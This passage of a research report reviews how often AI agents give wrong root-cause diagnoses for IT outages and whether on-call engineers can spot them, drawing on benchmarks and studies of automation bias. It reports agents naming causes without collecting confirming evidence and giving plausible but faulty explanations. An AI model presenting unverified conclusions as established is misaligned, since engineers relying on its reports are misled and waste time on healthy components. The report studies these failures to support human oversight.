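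The study's main limitation is its choice of models. Riddell and colleagues wanted models that a company could run on its own machines to keep its data private, so they included no leading proprietary model, and they warn that their findings may not apply to other models. All six models they tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the study is more reliable evidence of what kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them.

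### What stronger models still get wrong

In a study closer to current practice, Lu and colleagues collected 5,000 investigations of 500 simulated incidents in a train-ticket booking system. They used nine agent designs with Qwen 3.5 Plus and repeated one of them with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each incident, they traced the actual path of the fault so they could compare it with the path the agent followed.

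With that one design, Sonnet failed on 50 incidents and Qwen on 104. Two of the researchers read all 154 failed investigations and recorded what had gone wrong. A single investigation could have several faults, and the most informative ones were these:

| Fault in the investigation | Sonnet, share of failures | Qwen, share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Confused the calling service with the one it called | 86% | 61.5% |
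| Named a kind of cause outside the permitted list | 82% | 20.2% |
| Did not test the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68.3% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 42% | 32.7% |
| Did not check the resources of a named component | 34% | 63.5% |
| Took silence for health | 30% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence | 28% | 34.6% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 51.9% |

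Qwen failed mainly by not collecting evidence, while Sonnet mainly misread evidence it had. However, the percentages are shares of each model's failures, and Sonnet had fewer failures. Sonnet confused the calling service with the called service in 43 investigations, compared with 64 for Qwen. Its advantage in collecting evidence was much larger, as it skipped the comparison with a healthy period in 13 investigations and Qwen did so in 54.

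Sivko thinks the model usually lacks the right data, while Palcuie sees Claude misread data it already has. Both problems occur. Missing evidence accounts for many failures, but these seem to decline faster than misreadings as models improve, so misreading makes up a larger share of the remaining failures. The evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from one comparison of two models.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues added instructions and tools that made agents survey the available data before starting and audit their reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark they tested. On the benchmark where they also counted the agents' mistakes, the share of runs in which agents left a claimed link between services untested fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. But agents misread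 which side of a call had failed about as often as before (13.6% of runs, compared with 11.8% previously). Lu and colleagues suggest that the additions helped agents gather evidence but did not fully correct how they interpreted it.

More data can even reduce accuracy. When Riddell and colleagues withheld request traces from the weaker models they tested, accuracy usually went up. The traces were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service had called which, ignoring other connections such as two services sharing a machine. Withholding metrics or logs, however, made the answers worse.

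A long investigation doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Sonnet averaged about 38 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 31 when it was right, and Qwen showed the same pattern. A correct cause can also come with a faulty explanation. Even in successful investigations, the links that agents drew between services scored at most 0.67 out of 1 for how well they matched the true ones. An engineer who tests such a suggestion by following its explanation could reject a correct answer.

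*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tested 11 language models, gives another example of an agent not changing course. After confirming that the connections between services are normal, an agent may fail to check the gateway that routes outside traffic to them, or the gateway's configuration. The paper does not report how often this happens.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 investigations from ITBench, a set of simulated IT tasks, and found that stronger models had fewer kinds of failure in each failed investigation. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, which sometimes lost track of the alerts it had started from. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped before checking its conclusion against them.

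Sebin and colleagues call poor checking of this kind the strongest predictor of failure, although they also list it among the flaws from which an agent can recover. They welcome isolated failures because developers can repair them more easily. But these failures may be worse for the on-call engineer, because a single bad step in an otherwise orderly investigation is probably harder to spot than a collapse. A better model could therefore make fewer but more believable mistakes.

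Their remedy is to stop the model from evaluating its own output and to require outside proof, such as a cleared alert, before it finishes. But an alert clears only after a repair, so this proof comes too late to help an engineer choose which repair to try.

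## How often the suggested root cause is wrong

Scores for AI diagnosis in late 2026 range from about 50% to 100%, depending on the test. On the *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, a continuously updated table from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. On *RCA Bench*, from the monitoring software company Edge Delta, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.967 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 1.000. Edge Delta's results could be cited as evidence that better models will remove the errors, but scores on both tests depend on which incidents the testers chose and which answers they accepted as correct. Neither test measures how often suggestions would be right in a real outage.

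### What a score on ITBench-AA means

ITBench-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of an IBM benchmark. It contains 59 Kubernetes incidents, 40 public and 19 private. The private ones are less likely to have been in a model's training data. The faults include exhausted resource quotas, failed rollouts and broken network connections. The agent receives a saved snapshot of the system, with alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and a map of the application. It has up to 100 turns to examine these files, then lists the components it proposes as root causes. Each model attempts every incident three times.

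Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives an attempt a score of zero if it misses any of the true root causes. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed causes that are true root causes. In an example from the agent's instructions, the only root cause is an exhausted memory quota. A group of services has used up the quota, so Kubernetes cannot start new copies of an advertising service, and that service degrades.

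| Components the agent lists | Score |
|---|---|
| The quota | 1 |
| The quota and the advertising service | 1/2 |
| The quota, the advertising service and an unrelated database | 1/3 |
| The advertising service | 0 |

A model would average 50% if it listed only the quota in one attempt, both the quota and the advertising service in another, and only the advertising service in a third.

The 56.2% is an average score, not the share of correct diagnoses. An attempt scores above zero only if it lists every true cause, and the maximum score is 1. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have found every true cause in at least 56.2% of its attempts and missed one or more in at most 43.8%. It listed every true cause and nothing else in at most 56.2% of attempts.

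The scoring rule is harsh on models that name the tool the testers used to inject the fault. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) explains that models which investigate for too long tend to add symptoms or this tool to their list of causes, and both lower the score. A listed symptom would waste a real engineer's time, but a real outage has no injection tool, and a model that names it in a test has arguably traced the failure one step further than the testers wanted.

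When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026). The best score has since risen by about nine points, equivalent to roughly five incidents. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra came out after GPT-5.6 Sol and takes the fewest turns per investigation (12.9 on average), but it is not in the top three. The even newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not in the top three either, though Artificial Analysis may not have tested them.

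### Progress since 2023

In 2023, the best predictor that Zhang and colleagues worked with, which used GPT-4, was right 43.4% of the time. Meta reported 42% a year later, but that figure measures something quite different.

Meta built a system that picks out five code changes that might have caused a failure. When Meta tested it on old investigations, using only the information available when each one began, the change responsible was among the five in 42% of them. Meta keeps the code for its web products in one shared repository, where thousands of recent changes might explain a failure. The system first cut these to a few hundred with simple rules, such as checking who owns the code. A small language model, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained on past investigations, then read up to 20 changes at a time and picked five. The system pooled the picks and repeated the process until five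 changes remained.

Meta reports 42% accuracy, which means the right change was among the system's five suggestions in 42% of replays. An engineer would still have had to pick it out of the five. In the other 58% of replays, all five suggestions were wrong. Engineers would not have seen all of those wrong lists, because Meta withholds answers when the system has low confidence.

The first results on OpenRCA, a dataset of 335 failures in three enterprise systems with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry, were much worse. In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the leaderboard of Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025). With an agent built for the task, it got 11.34% of the failures completely right and 17.31% partly right. A later entry in LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. An answer earns its point only if every element is correct, which can include the time the fault began. *DataTrace*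 (2026), a paper from November, still describes strong models as solving well under half of the cases.

Meta's 42% and OpenRCA's 11% come from different tasks and scoring methods, so the gap does not mean that models got worse between 2024 and 2025. Only repeated results on the same test can show a trend. The best score roughly tripled on OpenRCA and rose by about a fifth on ITBench-AA. Errors are becoming rarer, but they are still far from eliminated on these two tests.

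Edge Delta's perfect scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 scores 0.917 on Edge Delta's tasks but 46% on ITBench-AA, so Edge Delta's incidents must be easier, its grading more lenient, or both. One group of its tasks is labeled "no-code-cause", which suggests that in the others the fault is in the program's code, where an agent can read it. The results are good evidence that the best models can solve the kind of incidents Edge Delta chose, but the tasks can't measure much further progress because some models already have perfect scores.

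### Simple set-ups beat hand-built ones

Some low scores are caused by the software around the model. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. It compared three simple set-ups with five agents from earlier research and seven statistical methods that use no language model. The first set-up sent the model a package of evidence and asked for an answer in a single call, the second let the model query the telemetry freely, and the third was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which writes its own analysis programs. The designers of the five earlier agents had fixed part of the investigation in advance, for instance as a standard procedure or a vote among several copies of the model.

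A method counted as right if the first component it named was a root cause. On three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups were right 65% to 77% of the time on average, and Codex was the best of them. The hand-built agents were right 16% to 53% of the time, and the statistical methods 6% to 39%. Picking a component at random would have been right 5.5% of the time.

One incident in an online shop shows how a fixed procedure can miss the cause. A configuration fault had cut off the inventory service, so the shopping cart's calls to it were refused. The cart's log contained 43 lines recording refusals before the fault and 609 during it. One hand-built agent matched the incident to a generic procedure that had no step for reading logs, and blamed the cart. Another followed the chain of calls and checked the calls each service was receiving. The inventory service was no longer receiving any, so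 this agent also stopped at the cart. All three simple set-ups found the refusals and named the inventory service.

This complicates Sivko's view that the hard part is preparing the right data for the model. When a program selected the evidence for a single model call, the first answer was right 65% of the time. When the model fetched its own evidence, the figure was 73% with database queries and 77% with Codex. Good telemetry still has to exist, but a capable model seems to choose from it better than rules written in advance. Bi and colleagues did not test this directly by removing the fixed steps from one of the older agents. They also left out several designs, including *EviRCA* (2026), which separates extracting evidence from reasoning about it.

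Stronger models did better still. GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex and high reasoning effort had the best result in the study, 88.9%, so its first answer was wrong in about one incident in nine. Each diagnosis cost 26 cents and took a little under five minutes. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test Anthropic's Fable or Opus models, so the best current figure may be higher.

The stronger model's main advantage was consistency. When Bi and colleagues ran the cheap GPT-6 Luna three times on the same incidents, it solved about a third of them in only one or two runs. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this share was only 7% to 8%. So for many incidents, whether a weak model gives the engineer a right or wrong suggestion depends on luck. Asking again would often produce a different answer, but the engineer would still have to work out which one to believe.

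GPT-6 Astra, which is outside the top three on ITBench-AA, was right 86.7% of the time in this study. The scoring explains part of the gap, because Bi and colleagues ignored any extra components after a correct first answer. The choice of incidents also matters, since the 17 from IBM's ITBench and one other dataset were the hardest for the simple set-ups, and even Codex averaged only 71% on them.

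### Right answers without the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* checks how an AI agent investigates an incident as well as whether it finds the right cause. Its researchers injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. They confirmed that each fault had taken effect and saved the system's responses to a set of diagnostic commands, so every agent could investigate the same incident by choosing which commands to run. For each fault, they also worked out which facts an investigator would need to confirm the cause.

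A correct answer had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. On the shop, the 11 models averaged 59% correct, and the best, GLM-5.1, got 78%. On the ticket site, they averaged 49%, and the best, GPT-5, got 68%. These models are no longer the strongest, and the set-up around them also affects the results. With Codex and a higher limit on commands, GLM-5.1 got 86% on the shop.

These averages combine very different results for easy and hard faults. On the ticket site, GPT-5 solved 88% of the faults the researchers classed as easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard faults were slowdowns, such as delayed network traffic, in which every component can look healthy. The best model on them, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29%. An engineer who trusts an agent because it correctly diagnoses failed startups and full quotas would have no warning that it usually fails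 to diagnose slowdowns.

GPT-5 also named the right cause without collecting confirming evidence in 33.1% of the cases on the shop, nearly half of its correct answers there, and in 29.4% of the cases on the ticket site. In one case, response times in the product catalogue had jumped from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the service's code, but it had never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. Its list of permitted fault types included such a delay.

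The researchers read 100 of these under-supported successes, from three models, to see whether their standard was too strict. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a telling log message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed while other causes were still possible. The standard was too strict in only 5, where the agent had reached the answer by a valid route that the researchers had overlooked. *DataTrace* cites a similar result from the successor to OpenRCA, in which a large share of the correct answers also lacked proper grounding.

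GPT-5's answers on the shop were right more often when its evidence was complete. Calculations from the published figures show that about 39 of every 100 investigations had complete evidence, and about 35 of those (90%) ended in a right answer. Of the roughly 61 with incomplete evidence, about 33 (54%) did. The much smaller Qwen3-14B was right only about 60% of the time even with complete evidence. An engineer can't directly check whether the evidence is complete as the researchers did, because they already knew each fault and so knew which evidence to look for.

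### Wrong, incomplete and missing answers

Benchmarks usually count everything short of a correct answer as a failure, but not all failures mislead an engineer to the same degree.

The worst diagnoses send the engineer to a healthy component. GPT-5 failed to name the right component in 14% of cases on the shop and 30% on the ticket site. In about 15% of its cases on the ticket site, Qwen3.5-Plus identified the type of fault correctly but not the component. The ticket site's services share a database, and when it fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it. An engineer who reads that a service has a database problem and finds database errors in its log could reasonably start repairing the service instead of the database.

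The reverse error, finding the right component but not the right type of fault, does less harm because the engineer would still look in the right place, though perhaps with the wrong repair in mind. GPT-5 made this error in about 18% of the cases on the shop.

ITBench-AA gives a score of zero to an agent that finds only one of two independent causes, but a partial answer can still be useful. In the Microsoft 365 outage, for example, identifying only the Teams failover would have pointed engineers to part of the problem.

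A missing answer doesn't mislead anyone, although the engineer may lose a few minutes waiting for it. The study by Bi and colleagues nevertheless counted each unfinished incident as an error, and one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, finished only 69 to 86 of the 90. Under such a rule, the weak answers that Meta withholds would also count as errors, even though withholding them protects engineers. The rule matters less than it might because models rarely decline to name a cause.

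For these reasons, the share of suggestions that mislead is smaller than the share that a benchmark marks as failed. Measuring the difference requires reading the answers, and most leaderboards do not publish how many of the failed answers were misleading.

### Why production could be better or worse

Most of the faults in these tests are cleaner than real ones. Every incident in *Cloud-OpsBench* has a single fault, which the researchers caused themselves. They discarded 46 of 800 planned faults because the symptoms were unstable or could not be diagnosed. Bi and colleagues kept 348 of the 542 incidents they screened, excluding any with several faults and 56 in which they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry. Tests need this screening because they require a known and discoverable answer, but on-call engineers also have to handle the kinds of incidents it removes. Cloudflare's status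 page failed for an unrelated reason during its outage, and the Microsoft 365 outage happened only because two conditions coincided.

Agents in a benchmark also receive help that they would not have in a real incident. *Cloud-OpsBench* lists the permitted components and fault types, so the agent only has to choose among them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that OpenRCA also has a fixed vocabulary of fault reasons. Bi and colleagues told each method which period was abnormal and which earlier period was healthy. They also cite audits in which simple rules, or guesses made without any telemetry, scored highly on some public datasets. A high score on such a dataset may depend more on patterns in how people injected the faults than on the agent's skill.

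Diagnosis also depends on knowledge that no snapshot contains. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that benchmarks largely fail to measure the hardest parts of the work, which are causation, scale and the structure of the system. Traversal sells AI diagnosis and has a reason to play down public scores, but the point about structure is sound. The demonstration shop has only 11 services and appears in many studies, so a model's training data may have included its layout. That data won't have covered a bank's internal systems, or why someone configured them as they did.

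Other differences favour the agent in production. Many real failures follow a release, and an agent with access to the deployment history can look for one. Faults that researchers inject often leave no such record. A company's agent can also learn from earlier incidents. *Cloud-OpsBench* gave three models examples of successful investigations with similar symptoms, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop. It fell from 58% to 56% on the ticket site, perhaps because similar symptoms there more often had different causes. Engineers on a service whose incidents mostly repeat may therefore see far fewer wrong suggestions than the benchmarks imply. But they will often recognize a repeated incident without help, so the errors will be concentrated in unfamiliar incidents, where engineers have the least to compare a suggestion with.

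A single average is also a poor guide to any one company. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems. They object that engineers often read the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, for example, GLM-5.1 beats GPT-5 by ten points on the shop but loses by fifteen on the ticket site.

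Direct evidence from production is scarce, since Malhotra gives no error rate for Claude and many companies cannot measure one for their own agents. A company can use Meta's method to estimate its agent's error rate by replaying past incidents, giving the agent only what was known at the start, and counting the answers that would have sent an engineer to the wrong place. The count will only be as accurate as the company's incident reviews, and it should include incidents for which nobody ever found a cause, because a believable answer is hardest to refute in those cases.

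## Whether engineers can tell a wrong suggestion at first sight

A wrong suggestion does little harm if the engineer sees the mistake and moves on. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether on-call engineers can do this, by giving them wrong AI root causes in a real or simulated incident and counting how many they rejected.

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, came closest to real on-call work. For 17 weeks they followed eight engineers who took turns on call for an online data reporting service. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 commented on each of the 232 new tickets, typically within 36 seconds. The engineers came from the team that develops the service and knew that the final decision was theirs.

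In the second half of the study, another agent read each ticket after the engineers had resolved it. It compared the first comment with the steps that had solved the problem, then proposed changes to the runbook, the team's written instructions for handling known failures. This comparison could also have shown how often the first comment was wrong and whether the engineer had followed it. But D'Antonio and Xie treated the differences as gaps in the runbook and did not report a count of errors. Nobody knows how many of the tool's mistakes the engineers caught, though they praised it and wanted to keep it.

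The remaining evidence comes from people who were not on call: tutors, question-answering teams, online workers, and programmers fixing bugs with unreliable aids. The programmers are the closest match to on-call engineers, because debugging also means reasoning back from a symptom to a fault.

### Good writing and true causes

An engineer can tell within a few seconds of reading whether a suggestion is clear, names services that exist and accounts for the symptoms in the alert. The firmware suggestion that Zhang and colleagues describe would have passed all three checks. Checking whether the cause is correct requires facts outside the text, such as whether the supposed fault began before the symptom and whether some other fault would have produced the same symptom. The second is especially hard to check because the engineer has to think of an explanation that the suggestion does not mention.

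Even a correct answer can be hard to recognize. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave graduate students a tool that ranks the lines of a program by how suspicious they are, based on which lines run when a test fails. The students looked for two bugs, one in a version of Tetris and one in a library that reads XML files. Ten students opened the faulty line from the tool's list, but only one stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. They could not tell that the line was faulty without understanding the code around it.

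Unlike the bare lines of code these students saw, a root-cause suggestion includes an explanation, so the on-call engineer has more to go on. But people may trust an explanation for the wrong reasons. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that the features of an explanation that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

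A fuller presentation may also make people agree with the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. The plainest version gave only the overall advice, and the richest added explanations and separate advice for each kind of data. Participants who saw the richest version accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the plainest. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. They scored higher because they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. Across all trials, participants overrode the AI 30.5% of the time, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

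### Programmers with misleading aids

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave 95 students, software engineers and online workers five real bugs to fix. Some were told only which part of the program contained the bug. Others saw a patch (a proposed code change) generated by a repair program. Each bug had two patches that passed the available tests, but developers and students in an earlier survey had found one less acceptable than the other.

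Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, studied 36 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies as they debugged 16 real bugs. One group received an accurate list of ten suspicious lines of code, with the faulty line among the first five. A second group received a mediocre list of ten, with the faulty line between sixth and tenth. A third group received no list.

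| Study | Aid | Correct fixes | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Location of the bug only | 48% | 17.3 |
| Tao and colleagues | Less acceptable patch | 33% | 16.3 |
| Tao and colleagues | More acceptable patch | 71% | 14.7 |
| Xia and colleagues | None | 77% | 26 |
| Xia and colleagues | Mediocre list | 94% | 16 |
| Xia and colleagues | Accurate list | 98% | 11 |

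In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, people with a poor patch did worse than people with no patch. The drop was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between bugs and participants (p = 0.09), so it could be due to chance. The gain from a good patch is much more certain. The researchers had warned participants that a patch might not fix the bug and required them to justify their own solution. Participants also took about as long with a patch as without one, so they were probably not just copying it.

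One of the poor patches deleted the failing block of code. People who saw it did as well as those who knew only the bug's location. Tao and colleagues speculate that a fix this crude made them suspicious. If so, a believable wrong suggestion does more harm than an obviously bad one, although this is a guess about one bug.

The result from Xia and colleagues suggests the opposite. The first five entries on the mediocre list were always wrong, yet people who used it fixed more bugs, and fixed them faster, than people with no list. They could reject a wrong line quickly by setting a breakpoint (a marker that pauses the program at that line), running the failing test and checking the variables. An engineer usually can't pause a live service to inspect it. The mediocre list also always contained the true fault and came with no argument for any entry, whereas an AI suggestion often gives a single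 cause with an argument for it. So this study shows that professionals recover well from bad leads when the right one is on the same list and each takes a minute to test.

A wrong suggestion can also help if it is close to the fault. When Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th to 35th place on the list, four students reached the bug through a different line in the same function. The move made no significant difference to how long students took, though the comparison included only ten students. An AI suggestion that names the right component but the wrong fault may help in the same way.

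Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, told two groups of developers which line was defective. One group also received five patches for that line, only one of them correct, but produced no more correct fixes than the other group. Unlike the participants in Xia's experiment, who used a list to find where to look, both groups already knew the location, and the patches offered only a choice among repairs that had all passed the tests. An on-call engineer who receives several plausible causes for a fault in a known service is in a similar position.

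### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) studies the closest counterpart to a believable wrong root cause: a deceptive bug fix, which passes every test in the project but does not fully repair the bug. Forty computer science students, with a median of six years of programming experience, worked on real bugs from open-source projects. In some sessions they had only the project's tests, and in others they also had a suggested fix that was either correct or deceptive. They did not know whether a person or a program had written the fix, or whether it was correct.

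When the suggestion was correct, 93.3% of participants repaired the bug, but when it was deceptive, 67.5% submitted a flawed fix that passed the tests. Deceptive suggestions did not cause all of these flawed fixes, because participants also submitted 11 such fixes in sessions without a deceptive suggestion. Even so, a deceptive suggestion cut the odds of success by 65% compared with tests alone.

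This experiment is relevant to incidents because the students could run tests, and the passing results were reassuring. An engineer who adds servers after a cache is lost can be reassured in the same way if the errors subside for a while. Otherwise, the experiment only loosely resembles an incident. The participants were students working on unfamiliar code with no customers waiting, and they were judging a repair, while an on-call engineer has to judge a diagnosis, usually without tests for it.

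The students sensed a difference, since they rated the deceptive suggestions lower in quality than the correct ones. Most still did not reject or fix the deceptive ones. An engineer who feels mildly uneasy about a root cause but has no better idea may do the same.

### Why usefulness ratings don't settle the matter

Engineers mostly view these tools favourably. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps*, an early paper on AI suggestions, Ahmed and colleagues asked Microsoft engineers to rate the suggestions for their own incidents, and the engineers found them useful. These ratings are good evidence that engineers want such a tool, but they provide little evidence about whether engineers can spot its mistakes.

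An engineer's rating of a tool doesn't show whether the engineer can spot its wrong suggestions. Suppose a tool makes ten suggestions and four are wrong. One engineer rejects all four, while another follows all four and loses time on each. Both could rate the tool 4 out of 5 because the six correct suggestions helped them. A rating given before the true cause is known is even less informative, because it can reflect only how plausible the suggestion seems.

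In a study by Eladawy and colleagues, participants rated their likelihood of using such suggestions in future at 9 out of 10 on average, even though most of them had submitted a flawed fix when the suggestion was deceptive.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts a stricter standard called appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To measure it, a researcher has to know which suggestions were wrong and record what the engineer did with each one, and an average rating doesn't include either.

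### How often people follow wrong advice

In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* how online workers handled hard questions with AI help. The questions included science problems, long reading passages, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. For each question, GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers and briefly explained each. The researchers used only questions on which the model had low confidence, and their main analysis covers 122 of them.

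When the model's own answer was right, 77.0% of participants adopted a suggestion, compared with 61.0% when it was wrong. Of those who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong, 22.0% were still right, presumably because the second of the two suggestions was sometimes correct. This means about 48% of participants in these cases adopted a wrong answer.

Wrong suggestions did not measurably lower people's accuracy. On the questions the model got wrong, participants with suggestions were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% for people working alone. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.213), and the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 13 percentage points. On the questions the model got right, suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%.

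These results are consistent because the questions were so hard. On the questions the model got wrong, people working alone also got four out of five wrong, so a wrong suggestion usually replaced another wrong answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls people over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better by themselves. By that definition, many of Xu's participants were not over-reliant. The same may be true of an engineer who would not have found an obscure fault quickly anyway. But unlike someone taking a quiz, the engineer can lose time by acting on the wrong answer.

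Wrong suggestions also did harm that the average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and most assisted participants answered incorrectly, although most unaided participants had answered correctly. On 18 others, most assisted participants found the right answer despite two wrong suggestions. People did well when a suggestion was close to the truth and easy to correct, but badly on tedious questions, where they seemed to rely on even a wrong suggestion instead of working carefully.

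The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were much harder to mislead. When a team's first answer was correct, incorrect AI advice changed it only 1.7% of the time. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from correct advice, so they erred towards caution. The main difference from Xu's experiment may be that these teams already had an answer when they weighed the AI's. On-call engineers often don't have one yet, because an agent that comments within 36 seconds of a new ticket will usually post its suggestion before they open a dashboard.

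### Automation bias, anchoring and working conditions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarizes decades of research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the aid did not flag. For example, an engineer might upgrade healthy firmware because the agent suggested it, or never check the storage layer because the agent's report did not mention it.

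A single wrong root cause can lead to both errors, because naming one component implies that the others are fine. Liu and Gao's experiments suggest that such reassurance is easy to accept, although they tested language models, not people. They asked models to find security flaws in code and gave them false notes about it. Notes claiming that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes claiming that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the models searched for the check and found it. A second model asked to review a diagnosis may therefore fail to recheck what the first one ruled out.

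In medicine, a systematic review cited by Liu and Gao found that incorrect advice from decision-support software leads clinicians to make errors of commission, meaning that they act on the wrong advice. The way the software presents the advice and the effort needed to verify it both affect the outcome. The experiment with nurses that Reed cited fits this pattern. Like on-call engineers, clinicians have expertise and responsibility, but a patient's chart contains much less evidence than a cloud service's telemetry.

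Anchoring, or staying too close to the first explanation considered, can occur alongside automation bias. Xu's participants tended to settle on the first of the two suggestions and discount the second, even when the second was right. The first explanation can also be the person's own. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that teams passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time after one AI agreed with their wrong answer. An engineer who already suspects the latest release, and then reads an AI message naming it as the cause, may see the match as independent confirmation, even though the model may have named the release only because releases are a familiar cause.

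Time pressure and unfamiliar services make checking harder. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. Some said they gave up judging what the AI produced and ended up with a program they could not understand, which made them rely on the AI even more. They described being pushed towards this by unfamiliar technology, deadlines they did not control, and an expectation that they would use AI. Relaxed deadlines helped some of them recover their judgement. These are the students' own reports about weeks of project work, but an on-call engineer can face all three conditions within minutes.

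The effect of fatigue is less certain, because none of these studies set out to test tired people. Fatigue probably makes engineers more likely to accept a wrong suggestion because checking it takes effort. If alert participants in a one-hour session used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions, an engineer woken at three in the morning has more reason to do so.

### Whether expertise protects

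Palcuie recognizes Claude's mistaken diagnosis of a server shortage, but he fears a newcomer would not. The experiments only partly support the idea that experience protects people from wrong suggestions.

Tao and colleagues split their participants by experience with the programming language Java. The more experienced half fixed 60% of the bugs when they knew only the location and 45% when they had a poor patch. The less experienced half fixed 44% with the location alone, about the same as the more experienced half with a poor patch. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience helped people recognize deceptive suggestions, but all their participants were students, so veterans might have done better.

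Outside programming, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. Tutors still went wrong significantly more often than people who saw no AI suggestion. When the AI gave its reasoning in writing, the two groups did not differ significantly, though tutors may still have had an advantage that the study could not detect. This matters for incidents because an AI root cause nearly always comes with written reasoning.

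In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the teams that were best at answering questions were not the best at deciding when to accept the AI's help. One strong team ignored good advice, while one weak team followed bad advice. Teams of middling skill best balanced these two risks. An experienced engineer may likewise lose more by dismissing correct suggestions than by believing wrong ones.

Knowing the specific system probably helps engineers spot a wrong suggestion more than years of experience do. Palcuie catches the server-shortage error because he knows how the cache behaves. The students in Cassee's study who kept using their own judgement relied on knowledge of the technologies the AI was using. Tao and colleagues deliberately recruited people who did not know the code, and some of these participants said they would have used the patches more confidently if they had understood the program better. The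 study's results may therefore understate how well engineers judge suggestions about a service they built.

The eight engineers that D'Antonio and Xie followed had this advantage, since they worked on the service they were on call for. But an incident often starts in a service that belongs to another team. When an agent suggests a cause in a database or network that the engineer has never worked on, the engineer has to judge it without this advantage, even if they are an expert in the failing service.

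### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

Hebert and Reed argue that people stop watching a system that is usually right. If so, engineers may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

In the debugging studies, by contrast, visible errors destroyed trust. Several of Parnin and Orso's students abandoned the tool after what they felt were too many false leads. Xia's professionals stopped trusting their list if they had worked through it without finding the fault, and one gave up on the tool because the wrong entries at the top annoyed him so much. Trust presumably also rises after successes, but none of these experiments varied how often the aid was wrong over a long period, so they do not show how quickly or how far vigilance fades.

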